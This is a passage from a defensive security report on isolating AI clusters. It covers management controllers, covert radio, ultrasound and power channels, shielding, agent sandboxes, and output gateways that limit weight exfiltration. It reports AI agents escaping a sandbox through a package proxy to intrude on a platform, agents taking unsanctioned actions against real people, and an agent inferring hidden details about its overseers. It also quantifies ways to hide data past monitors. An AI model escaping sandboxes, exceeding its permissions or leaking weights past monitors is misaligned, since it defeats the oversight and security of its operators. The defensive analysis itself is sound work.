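Some debug paths don't need physical access. According to Moore, two common BMC chips, ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500, shipped with four internal connections switched on, including a serial debug path. These connections exposed the BMC's entire memory to software with administrator rights on the server. Researchers made this public in January 2019. Firmware can turn the connections off, but affected parts continued to ship for years. Some server boards also connect the main processor's JTAG port to the BMC so that engineers can investigate crashes remotely. On those boards, the BMC's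 login also protects the debug port.

Repairs take equipment out of the guarded room. This can be routine in an AI cluster, where Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures as occurring daily and sometimes hourly. A failed mainboard may go to a repair centre in another country, where engineers have the tools and perhaps the keys to open its debug ports. The BMC's storage can hold passwords, network addresses and logs, and unlike ordinary memory, it keeps them after the power goes off. Moore found that every BMC in the study stored passwords in a reversible form. A single discarded board can therefore expose the whole fleet if every machine shares one administrator password.

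Incoming parts are also a risk. A refurbished board may have old or altered firmware, or a debug port left unlocked after repair. Moore warned that counterfeit or second-hand components can connect to a server's internal management bus, where the other parts accept any component that is attached. New parts from a known supplier cost more, but the saving on refurbished ones is hard to justify for a room that holds model weights.

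### The checks, in order

The standard US advice is *Harden Baseboard Management Controllers*, which CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published in June 2023. CISA (2023) wrote in its announcement that organisations often overlook strong passwords, firmware updates and network separation. Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said that attackers could use BMC firmware to control a critical server remotely "while bypassing traditional security tools". The guidance is for ordinary organisations, so operators of an isolated AI system need to go further on several points.

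The reviewer should start with the management network, because a mistake there exposes every server at once. The joint guidance recommends putting BMCs on a separate VLAN, a virtual network that shares switches and cables with others. That separation depends on the switch's settings, so an isolated room should have separate switches for management. The reviewer should also confirm that no BMC is using a shared port. Moore also advised isolating each BMC from the others instead of placing many on one VLAN. This isolation matters a great deal in a cluster of 2,000 servers, because an intruder in one BMC could then directly reach only the administrators' systems, which should have stronger defences.

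The reviewer should next check whether the management network has any route outside. This includes links to the office network, to a supplier's support service and to any monitoring product that sends data to the cloud. It also includes administrators' laptops that connect to both the management network and the internet, even at different times. The operator should show that a connection attempt from the management network to an outside address fails, and that someone receives an alert about it.

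The reviewer can then check the firmware. The operator should have a list of the approved version for each model, a record of the last update and a way to verify what is running. Asking the BMC for its version number isn't enough, because malware can fake an upgrade, as iLOBleed did. A hardware root of trust, a separate protected component that checks firmware before it runs, gives much better evidence. The operator should also check the maker's digital signature on each update before carrying it into the room. TechSpot reported that some Supermicro, H3C and Dell systems had weaknesses in how they verified firmware, so the reviewer should ask whether the installed models are among them.

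After that, the operator should turn off whatever nobody uses, starting with IPMI. Patching can't fully fix IPMI's password problem, because its specification requires the BMC to send the information that makes offline guessing possible. Redfish, a newer management interface, avoids that problem, but the AMI flaw on CISA's list was in Redfish, so it also needs updates and restricted access. Virtual disks, remote screens and serial over LAN should be off unless someone can explain why they are on. The operator should also block the server's own access to its BMC where the hardware allows it. Moore noted that companies renting out whole physical servers already do this, which suggests it is practical for large fleets.

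If the operator doesn't use the BMCs, unplugging their network cables is a good start, but the controllers keep running and their internal connections remain. Unused BMCs still need updates and strong passwords, because someone may connect them later. SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers* includes unused BMCs in its summary of the joint advice.

The reviewer should ask for the lock status of the debug ports on the accelerators, main processors and BMCs separately, because a locked GPU doesn't show that the BMC is locked. Where a chip supports attestation, the operator should collect a signed report when the machine arrives, after every repair and at regular intervals. An isolated room can't contact the maker's verification service, so the operator has to bring in the reference data and check the reports locally. For a chip without attestation,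 the reviewer may have only the maker's written statement, which the assessment should record as a statement rather than a test result.

Repairs can undo all the earlier work. Two members of staff should be present when an outside engineer opens a server, and the engineer should use the operator's laptop and tools. Before a board leaves, the operator should erase its storage, delete its BMC accounts and replace any password or key it held. If the board is too damaged to erase, the operator should destroy it, even if it has to pay for a replacement. A board full of AI chips can be expensive, so the operator should agree in the purchase contract who pays. When a replacement arrives, the operator should repeat the firmware and debug checks before connecting it.

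### Can a large cluster do without remote management?

Operators may object that these rules make a large cluster impossible to run, and they have a strong case for keeping the BMCs. If a server fails every few hours, staff can't search hundreds of cabinets with a screen and keyboard each time, and a stalled training run can leave thousands of expensive chips idle. With BMCs, they can identify the failed machine and often restart it within minutes.

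But this only supports managing servers from outside the cabinet, not from outside the building. The operator can put the administrators in a guarded room on the same site and end the management network there. The administrators keep every function of the BMCs, and a restart takes no longer than before.

The main cost is staffing and support. The site needs qualified people at all hours, and a supplier's specialist has to travel there or give instructions by telephone. Updates have to be checked and carried in by hand, which delays urgent patches. These costs are probably small compared with the price of the hardware for a company with thousands of servers on one site, but they are much harder to bear for a company with twenty small sites and one central team.

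Such a company may reasonably keep an outside connection, but it should then stop describing the sites as air-gapped, restrict the link to named people and approved commands, and count the link's traffic towards the cap for the whole room. The twelve-server room doesn't need remote management, just as it didn't need the modem, so its operator can disconnect the BMC network and turn off the shared ports.

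## Judging unintended physical channels

The servers in the example room still affect their surroundings after the cables, ports and radios are closed off. Their circuits give off weak radio waves and magnetic fields, their fans make noise, their indicator lights blink, and their heat and power use rise and fall with their workload. Researchers have used all of these effects to get data out of computers with no network connection.

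Most of this research is about covert channels, which need the attacker's software inside the room. A side channel needs only an outsider who can observe the effects of the computer's normal work.

### What software alone has achieved

Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, in *BitJabber*, reported the fastest result that needs no change to the sending computer. They received radio emissions from the memory of office PCs at 300,000 bit/s, with fewer than 1% of the bits wrong, when the antenna was close to the PC, and at 100,000 bit/s when it was in the next room, behind 15 cm of concrete. The malware on the PC needed only an ordinary user's rights.

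The data rate through the wall is slightly higher than the payload rate of a serial line set to 115,200 bit/s. Sending a 1-terabyte model through the wall would take about two and a half years, but a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter would take nine days.

Most other results are far slower. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) also received radio emissions from memory and reached 1,000 bit/s at 3 metres, enough to send a 4,096-bit key in about four seconds. The malware also worked from inside a virtual machine, so that kind of software isolation is no defence. *LED-it-GO* (2017) reports up to 4,000 bit/s from a hard drive's indicator light. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) got at most 1 bit/s out of a computer through the power supply of its USB ports.

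In *When LoRa Meets EMR*, Shen, Liu and colleagues received data at 1.25 bit/s from memory emissions 137 metres away outdoors. In *Talking to the Airgap*, Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025) sent data in the opposite direction, using radio signals to reach small computers that have no radio.

Every result in this table needed malware on the isolated computer first.

| Medium | Reported rate | Distance | What else had to be in place | Source |
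|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory | 300,000 bit/s | Antenna close to the PC | Radio receiver | Zhan and colleagues |
| Radio from memory | 100,000 bit/s | Next room, through 15 cm of concrete | Radio receiver | Zhan and colleagues |
| Radio from memory | 1,000 bit/s | 3 m | Radio receiver | Guri |
| Radio from memory | 1.25 bit/s | 137 m outdoors | Radio receiver | Shen and colleagues |
| Light from a drive | Up to 4,000 bit/s | Line of sight | Camera or light sensor | *LED-it-GO* |
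| Mains current | 10 to 1,000 bit/s | Along the building's wiring | Current sensor on the wiring | Choi and colleagues |
| Ultrasound | Up to 166 bit/s | 8 m | Microphone | Staat and colleagues |
| Magnetic field | 40 bit/s | 1.5 m | Magnetic sensor | MIRI |
| USB power | 0.2 to 1 bit/s | Phone or mouse plugged into the computer | Administrator rights, and a way to watch the device | Choi and colleagues |
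| Heat | 1 to 8 bits an hour | 40 cm | Neighbouring computer with a temperature sensor | *LED-it-GO* |
| Radio, inbound | 1,000 bit/s | 20 m | 20-watt transmitter | Staat and colleagues |

These figures are safe to use only as orders of magnitude. Zhan and colleagues repeated an earlier radio attack whose developers had reported 0.087% errors at 1,000 bit/s. Using cheaper equipment in an ordinary office, they measured 4.7% errors. With the wall in between, the error rate rose to 38%, where guessing would give 50%. Published speeds for the same channel also differ. *LED-it-GO* lists one USB radio channel at 4,800 bit/s, but two later papers list it at 640 bit/s.

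The term "software-only" can also mislead. MIRI applies it to the mains result because the sending computer is unmodified, but someone still has to fit a sensor to the building's wiring.

House rules block many of these channels. Staff can leave phones, cameras and watches outside, and the operator can cover indicator lights, remove speakers and lock the electrical cupboards. Banning only phones isn't enough. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) studied ultrasound sent from an infected computer to an infected smartwatch on an employee's wrist. For USB power, Choi and colleagues recommend treating changes in the state of USB devices as security events. The operator can also forbid charging phones from the servers, which costs nothing.

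Radio is harder to deal with because it passes through walls. In one test, Shen and colleagues put a laptop in a building with reinforced concrete walls and five receivers 30 to 120 metres outside. Only two receivers lost any data, 11% of packets at one and 53% at the other. Shen and colleagues extrapolated their headline range of 250 metres from measurements in a room where the longest clear path was about 15 metres.

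It is hard to say how well these channels would work in a hall full of AI servers, because the radio tests used office PCs, laptops and a single server. Yu, Fu and colleagues objected that earlier demonstrations were less convincing because they relied on ideal radio conditions and fixed positions. Similar machines nearby did not drown out the signal in a test by Shen and colleagues, where more than 95% of packets still arrived with 40 identical desktops switched on around the transmitter.

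The inbound result matters for sending commands, which can be very short. Staat and colleagues tested 14 small devices, including cryptocurrency wallets and a drone, and all responded to radio signals. In the trials, 6.2% of the bits were wrong at 20 metres and none were wrong at 3 metres. The paper's figure of "up to 100 kbps" comes from a separate check that the signal's pattern was still recognisable, so 1,000 bit/s is the rate to use. The attacker must already control the device's firmware. The team tested bare circuit boards, and a metal enclosure removed the effect.

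Side channels need no malware. *Kraken* (2026) considers an attacker who studies an AI chip's radio emissions from a distance to recover the private adapter on a public language model. The attacker must already know the public model. If the whole model were proprietary, the attacker would have to recover every weight from the emissions, which is a much larger job.

### What planted hardware adds

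A hidden transmitter can be thousands of times faster than most of the software-only channels. MIRI collected data rates from engineering research, mostly unrelated to espionage. All of the transmission systems in that collection need purpose-built equipment at both ends.

| Medium | Rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound through steel | 17 Mbit/s | 63.5 mm |
| Ultrasound through aluminium | 2 Mbit/s | 50 mm |
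| Ultrasound through air | 800 kbit/s | 0.7 m |
| Ultrasound through air | 180 kbit/s | 6 m |
| Signals on power lines | Several Mbit/s | Along the wiring |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kbit/s (calculated, not measured) | 2 m |

Sending a 1-terabyte model at 17 Mbit/s would take a little over five days. But the engineers who sent data through steel had clean, flat surfaces and didn't need to hide anything, so a device concealed in a working rack would probably be slower. Someone would also have to get the device past delivery inspections and into the room, then place a receiver within range.

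The attacker might instead alter a chip before delivery. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) describes a malicious circuit in an AI accelerator that gradually leaks the model's weights by radio while the device communicates normally with other devices. The attack requires a chip with wireless functions, which data centre accelerators don't usually have.

Inspection is the main defence against planted hardware. Electronics buyers X-ray components and compare them with a known good sample to catch counterfeits, and the operator can ask for the same checks. These checks don't protect against malware that uses the server's own memory as a transmitter, so the reviewer should record the two risks separately.

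### How shielding and noise limit the rate

All of these channels are subject to a limit from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley formula:

C = B log2(1 + S/N)

C is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which the channel can carry data reliably. B is the width of the signal's frequency band, in hertz. S is the signal power at the attacker's receiver, and N is the noise power there. Heat is a slow channel mainly because temperatures change slowly, which makes B tiny. Radio can use a very wide band, so the defender has to lower S or raise N.

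Engineers express signal-to-noise ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. If a signal in a band 1 GHz wide arrives 30 dB above the noise, the limit on its data rate is about 10 Gbit/s. A shield that weakens the signal by 20 dB, a factor of 100, lowers the limit only to about 3.5 Gbit/s. Once the signal is well below the noise, though, each further 10 dB of shielding cuts the limit by about a factor of ten. A modest shield around a strong signal may therefore not be worth its cost.

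MIRI worked out what it takes to hold a 1 GHz band to 1 kbit/s:

log2(1 + S/N) = 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000001

S/N = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.00000069

That is about −62 dB, a signal roughly 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Shielding lowers S and a noise generator raises N, so the operator can combine the two. If signal and noise start out equal, 40 dB of shielding and 22 dB of extra noise would reach that ratio. However, the extra noise has to be present at the attacker's receiver, and the enclosure's walls weaken noise from a generator inside just as they weaken the signal.

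The formula gives a rate above zero as long as some signal gets out. Shen and colleagues put a server in a cage of thick aluminium foil that weakened its emissions by about 70 dB. At five of their twelve test positions, in the hall and other rooms, they still received more than 8.6 bit/s. At four others the rate dropped substantially, and at the remaining three they received nothing. A rate of 8.6 bit/s is too slow for stealing weights, but it would leak a 256-bit key in half a minute. They also estimated that a desktop's signal could survive 78 dB of attenuation, which they simulated by adding noise to a signal received at close range instead of building a better cage.

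Power cables are a weak point in any shield. A filter on the cable has to let the mains current through, so it also passes other low frequencies. With 10 kHz of bandwidth and equal signal and noise, Shannon's formula gives a capacity of 10 kbit/s per cable. MIRI counted 64 power cables on a group of eight racks, for a total of 640 kbit/s, and a signal 20 dB above the noise would raise that to 4.3 Mbit/s. A room with good walls and ordinary filters could therefore leak a hundred times more than the few kilobits per second that MIRI was prepared to accept. MIRI proposed adding noise to each cable and monitoring it, which it expected to lower the limit to tens of bits per second per cable.

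### MIRI's argument for tolerating a small leak

In May 2026, MIRI's technical governance team argued for tolerating a few kilobits per second. The team had in mind inspectors who check whether a data centre's owner is keeping to an international agreement. It argued that fairly cheap parts are enough to protect an AI cluster at that tolerance.

The design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with metal sheets between the racks and bends in the openings for air, water and cables. It also uses noise generators, as well as radio sensors to detect signals that shouldn't be there. Air gaps and soft mountings stop vibration from travelling between racks or into the floor. Cooling water falls through open air into a transparent tank, and this gap interrupts sound and electrical signals in the pipe. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if anyone drills up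 from below.

MIRI estimated that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of eight racks at $4 million each. It expected the total to stay below 1% of the cluster's cost. The estimate comes from a three-week research project, nobody has built a prototype, and the price of power filters in volume is uncertain. It also excludes guards and inspections, which could easily cost more than the parts. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy $40 million of equipment, as much as the parts for more than 250 groups would cost. Radio jamming also raises legal questions that MIRI set aside.

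The argument rests on three assumptions: guards and cameras protect the site, inspectors can arrive unannounced and open the hardware, and the adversary loses everything if caught once. It depends heavily on the third. If an owner has altered one rack in twenty and inspectors open ten at random, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one altered rack, assuming they never miss a device. That risk may well deter a government that would lose a treaty if caught. But a spy who has altered only one of a hundred racks faces a 10% chance of detection from the same inspection, and may be out of reach by the time anyone finds the device.

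For secrecy, then, the argument holds for the weights but not for keys or documents. At 1 kbit/s, a 256-bit key leaks in about a quarter of a second and a 30-kilobyte document in four minutes, and later inspection cannot undo the leak.

The operator of an isolated system has one advantage over MIRI's inspectors because they choose the hardware and can open any server without asking permission. In the treaty scenario, the adversary owns the building and can hide equipment anywhere in it. The operator can use MIRI's list of defences even where MIRI's tolerance for leaks is unsuitable.

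### TEMPEST shielding and its price

Governments have long worried about stray emissions. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of unintentional signals from equipment that could reveal classified information. The term also refers to protection against these signals. In 1985, the public learned how serious the problem could be when the researcher Wim van Eck showed that someone outside a building could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen inside from its radio emissions.

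The strictest shielding is a metal room. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, published by In Compliance Magazine, explains that the US specification NSA 94-106 calls for shielding of up to 100 dB, which reduces signal power by a factor of ten billion. This requires metal on all six sides, special doors, filters, and treatment of every opening. Many secure government offices have only radio foil between layers of plasterboard, which falls well short of that level. A reviewer told that a room is "shielded" should ask for the measured figure at each frequency, with the doors shut and all cables in place. The tests should also cover incoming signals, since Staat and colleagues noted that conventional emission tests measure only outgoing ones.

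Public prices for TEMPEST shielding are scarce. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) adds 100% to the ordinary building cost per square foot for a secure office that needs TEMPEST shielding, and 30% for one that needs only soundproofing. At the guidance's sample cost of $252.40 per square foot, the difference, which is the cost of the shielding itself, is about $177 per square foot, or about $177,000 for a room of 1,000 square feet (93 square metres) in 2012 prices.

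The guidance expired in 2014 and covers offices, so it probably understates the cost of shielding a data hall, where large air ducts, coolant pipes and power cables must pass through the shield. Even at several times the guidance's estimate, shielding one small room would cost less than a single $4 million rack. Protecting a whole organisation can cost far more. GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986) reported that the US Defense Department was spending an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars a year on such protection.

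The US government has not always shielded every sensitive room. Under *NSTISSI 7000*, a US instruction on TEMPEST reviews, a review doesn't by itself mean that a site needs countermeasures. If the site does need them, the reviewer is to recommend the most cost-effective one. Practice may have become stricter since. According to Adamo Security, a company in the business, the US Navy decided in July 2023 to require radio shielding in all its new secure facilities.

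### Whether to pay for this first

There is a strong case against spending on shielding early. Nearly all the published covert channels require the attacker to already have software on an isolated machine. Such an attacker would sooner use a forgotten modem or a USB drive, which is faster and doesn't need a receiver on the other side of the wall. ESET's survey of malware for air-gapped networks found that all of it used USB drives and none used a physical covert channel. Disconnecting the modem in the example room took a few minutes, whereas a shield around the room would not have blocked its cable to an outside antenna if the builders had only fitted a filter for the cable.

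The absence of confirmed cases is decent evidence about ordinary malware, because analysts took those programs apart and would probably have noticed such a function. It is much weaker evidence about the best intelligence services. A radio receiver in the next building leaves no trace on the server, and an agency that used one successfully would have no reason to publish. Government spending on TEMPEST suggests governments take the risk seriously, though much of that effort was aimed at side channels rather than malware.

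There are two reasons to act sooner. First, if the threat is an AI agent, it already runs software inside the room, which is the hardest precondition in the table to meet. The agent would still need someone outside with a receiver, and no published experiment shows an agent using such a channel. Second, fitting metal around all six sides of a working data hall means moving the servers out. An operator designing a new room for very sensitive keys should therefore decide on shielding before construction, even if other connections still need to be dealt with.

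For an existing room, the operator should first close the ordinary connections and enforce the rules on phones, watches and cameras. The reviewer can then check who has access to the spaces beyond each wall, above and below. If only the operator's own staff occupy the space within 10 metres in every direction, most of the published channels are out of range, and the long-range radio channel could expose only small secrets. If another company rents the office next door, the operator should have an engineer measure the signals coming through the wall, and move or shield the racks if any are usable.

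## Checking agent sandboxes and permitted outputs

Shielding a room does not block data that the operator chooses to let out. Stored model weights can sit on a disk without sending anything, so the operator can try to close every path from that disk to the outside. A working AI agent needs at least one path to stay open because it has to return results. It also writes logs that somebody reads, and it often fetches software packages (ready-made code that other programs depend on).

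The reviewer has to find out what the agents' sandboxes can reach beyond what the task requires, and then how much information the approved outputs could carry besides the answers.

### Services that stay on

Developers usually build a sandbox by blocking all connections except the few that ordinary software needs. These often include name lookup, which finds the network address for a name such as a website's. Novita AI, an AI cloud company, points out that people tend to see name lookup as routine infrastructure, although every lookup sends a request out of the sandbox. Operators may also log lookups less carefully than web traffic.

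| Service | Why sandboxes often allow it | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Most software uses names instead of numeric addresses | Does a server inside the room answer every lookup, and who reads its log? |
| Time | Logs and security certificates need correct clocks | Where does the room get the time, and can data travel back along that path? |
| Package fetching | Agents install code as they work | Who brings packages into the room, and what software stands between them and the agents? |
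| Telemetry | Engineers watch temperatures, speeds and loads | Who receives the readings, how precise are they, and how many leave each day? |
| Error reports | Developers want to know why a program crashed | Do reports go to a supplier automatically, and do they include the contents of memory? |
| Logs | Staff need a record of what the agents did | Who reads them outside the room, and can an agent write free text into them? |

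A reviewer can't settle these questions from a product's description. According to *DNS Tunneling in AI*, a post on a security forum, the sandbox for running code in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service allowed outbound name lookups. The post is a second-hand account of the research, so it is weak evidence about how the service works now. For better evidence, the reviewer can ask the operator to try looking up an outside name from inside the sandbox, and to show that the lookup fails and appears in a log.

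NVIDIA's security testers treat such controls as mandatory. Blockchain News reports that they advise blocking outbound connections except to approved destinations, and sending name lookups only to designated servers. They also want company-wide blocks that individual developers can't override. An isolated room can be stricter, because its agents have no reason to look up outside names.

An approved service can still have flaws. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reported that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. GitLab (2026) explained that the agent had left its sandbox through a flaw in a package proxy, an intermediary for downloads that the sandbox's rules allowed. In an isolated room, staff can instead carry in a fixed collection of packages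 and keep it on a machine with no onward connection. Agents then have to wait for new packages, which will annoy their users but is a modest drawback.

The reviewer should also ask what the agents can read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment showed that a sandbox can expose a good deal that its builders meant to hide, though it didn't show that the agent could send any of this out.

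### The agent as a capable insider

How much trouble agents could cause with an overlooked service depends on their hacking skill, which has risen quickly. The AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the institute reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run, without human help.

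*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 out of 12 tests and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

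The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9 reasonably concluded that the result doesn't mean anyone can use the public version to break into a real company.

These conditions are a weaker objection when the agent is inside an isolated room. Such an agent already has an account, tools and a place on the internal network, so it starts with more access than an outside attacker. Many operators assign their security staff to the outer boundary and have nobody watching traffic between the servers. An operator may also have chosen a model with fewer safeguards because the work requires one. The test supports the conclusion that the reviewer should expect an agent to find and use any weak connection it can reach, including a management controller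 on its own server, but it provides no evidence about crossing a gap where no connection exists.

A model's failure on the range is not much reassurance either. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it took part in the Hugging Face intrusion alongside an unreleased prototype.

Agents can also do harm that nobody asked for. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test that the institute ran 122 times across several models with access to the live internet. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed an unusual volume of data leaving its research systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour. An operator who measures outgoing data only once a month would have found out much later.

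The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes the institute made before resuming most of its work: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments.

In November, the Australian Signals Directorate published similar advice in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). It recommends limiting agents' permissions, giving them credentials that expire quickly, and practising an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The advice is for test environments rather than everyday operation, but all of it suits an isolated room. The reviewer should ask the operator to stop every agent, then watch and time the shutdown.

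### A gateway that records all traffic

An operator who treats the agents as insiders needs a way to check the approved outputs without the agents' cooperation. One of the most detailed designs comes from research on international agreements, where an inspector wants to check that a data centre's owner runs only the work it has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. Oxford University's AI governance initiative published the first version in April 2026.

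Each packet of network traffic has a payload, which is the content, and a header with delivery details. Some header fields can take almost any value, so they can carry hidden data. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that neither the owner nor the inspector controls. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes much of the information their timing could carry.

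The gateway then computes a hash of the payloads, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the full data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility that reruns the declared work. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, checking *k* of them finds at least one false record with probability

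1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give about a 96% chance of finding one, however much traffic there is.

Much of the design deals with distrust between the two sides. Optical splitters, for example, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. An operator guarding its own room doesn't have this problem, so it could build a simpler gateway and keep the full record itself.

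Cankaya and colleagues estimated what could still get out through the gateway of a cluster with 200,000 AI chips.

| Remaining channel | Estimated rate | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and order of packets | About 1.9 kbit/s from packet counts, potentially far more from their order | Fix the number and order of packets on each connection |
| Hidden data in the model's answers | About 40 Mbit/s | Make the model's answers exactly repeatable |
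| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kbit a day | Look for unusual failure rates |

They thought it "likely futile" to try to stop every bit from leaving the cluster. Nearly all useful results are too large for such slow channels, so they saw the remaining risk as a secret computation inside the cluster followed by a very short signal about its result. They left detecting the computation to other methods, such as monitoring the traffic between chips.

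The 40 Mbit/s estimate is hard to reconcile with that view. It assumes that every chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and that an attacker can hide 0.1 bits in each token, even though somebody checks the answers by rerunning the model:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bit/s

In the worst case, with the whole cluster at full load and the attacker controlling every answer, extracting a 1-terabyte model through this channel would take a little over two days. Cankaya and colleagues called the channel the main unsolved problem. Until somebody reduces how much data it can carry, bulk theft from a very large public service remains possible.

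The example room produces far less text. At 5 gigabytes of output a week and 2 bytes per token, its agents write about 2.5 billion tokens a week, which could hide about 31 megabytes of data. Leaking a 1-terabyte model at that rate would take more than 600 years, but a 100-megabyte private adapter would take about three weeks and a 1-megabyte source file about five hours. So the view that bulk theft is no longer the main risk holds for this room's weights, but the room's smaller secrets need separate limits, such as those from Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion.

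The gateway may be unable to verify some outgoing data, such as temperature readings or precise timestamps, so Cankaya and colleagues wanted rules limiting how much of it may leave. The recorded traffic makes it easy to check whether those rules are followed. The design doesn't restrict hidden messages coming in, and it works only if data has no other way out of the building.

Nobody has yet tested the complete device in hardware. A Python simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, while a typical link at a data centre's edge runs at 100 Gbit/s. However, similar packet-cleaning equipment has run at 100 Gbit/s. The researchers expected a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

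### Rerunning the model to check its answers

The estimate of 0.1 bits per token comes from 2025 work by Rinberg and colleagues on verifying inference, the process of running a trained model to get answers. In their scenario, an attacker controls the server that runs the model and hides the weights in ordinary-looking replies.

A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible token and then using a random number to pick one. A starting value called a seed determines the random numbers, so rerunning the same model with the same prompt and seed should produce almost the same answer. An attacker who hides data in the answer has to change some of the tokens, and a rerun can reveal the changes.

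In the proposed system, the operator logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks logged answers at random and checks them against a trusted copy of the model. The server can process a finished answer in a single pass. For short texts, this uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as generating the answer did.

Requiring an exact match would cause false alarms, because rounding errors vary with the order of calculations. Even without tampering, a rerun sometimes picks a different token. In the experiments, this could happen at only about 2% of tokens. The verifier therefore scores how plausible each token is, given normal rounding differences. It also checks how highly the model ranked the token, because an attacker can hide less data when only the top few choices pass.

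If the verifier would accept *A* different tokens at a given position in the answer, an attacker can hide at most log2(*A*) bits there, which is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two. This limit applies to any method of hiding data, so the defender doesn't have to guess which method the attacker will use.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, the verifier cut the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the maximum. They used this result to estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days. The false-alarm rate is 1% in the paper's abstract but 0.01% in its main text, and Cankaya and colleagues cite the lower figure. If the rate applies to single tokens, a 500-token answer has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm at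 0.01%, but more than a 99% chance at 1%.

The result assumes that the verification server is trustworthy, that nobody can alter the logs or predict which answers the server will check, that every answer matches a logged prompt, and that the attacker can't use a side channel. A small isolated room can meet some of these assumptions more easily than a public service can. It has so little traffic that the operator can check every answer before releasing it, which leaves no sample to predict. The operator should also separate the verification server from the agents, perhaps with a data diode, because an intruder who controls both servers can approve anything.

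The method detects hidden data but doesn't block it, so the operator has to decide how to respond. The operator could withhold the answer and generate a new one, or slow down a user whose answers keep failing the check.

Inference verification has a more serious gap for agents, which Rinberg and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. It catches a server that tampers with the model's answers, but not a model that leaks its weights as part of its normal behaviour. If an agent chose to put an encryption key in a report, the trusted copy would probably choose the same words, because it is the same model. Rerunning the model also can't verify the files that an agent's programs produce, only that the model wrote the programs. Inference verification is good protection against an intruder on the server, but to guard against the agent, the operator has to restrict what an output may contain, for instance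 by accepting only a number or a choice from a list where the job doesn't need free text.

### Compressing outputs to lower the cap

Greenblatt's argument for upload limits is stronger when a model's legitimate output takes up less space. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measures how far AI-written text can be compressed. Its basic method, like Greenblatt's scheme, uses the same small language model to predict the text at both ends of the link.

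On real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 18% of its size, or to 9% with the small model adapted to the subject. Code, which an isolated team's agents are likely to produce a lot of, shrank to 28% with the basic method and 10% with the right adapter. When the adapter was chosen automatically from the prompt, it matched the subject only 55% of the time, but the conversations still shrank to 10% on average because even a wrong adapter helped.

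If the example room's output compressed as much as these conversations, the operator could lower the room's cap of 1 gigabyte a day without refusing any legitimate answer. The row for short rewrites uses a middle value from tests on competition mathematics.

| Method | Size of output | Equivalent daily cap | Time for a 1-terabyte model to leave | Same model at 1.15 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
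| No compression | 100% | 1 GB | 2 years 9 months | About 5 months |
| Small language model | 18% | 180 MB | About 15 years | About 2 years |
| Small model adapted to the subject | 9% | 90 MB | About 30 years | About 4 years |
| Asking the model for a short rewrite | 3.5% | 35 MB | About 78 years | About 11 years |

The first two methods of compression return exactly the text that the model wrote. But both ends must compute identical probabilities, and a tiny rounding difference can make the rest of a message unreadable. An operator who controls both ends can reduce this risk by using the same hardware and software on each. A rewrite gives staff a different text from the original, and it may contain errors that they don't notice.

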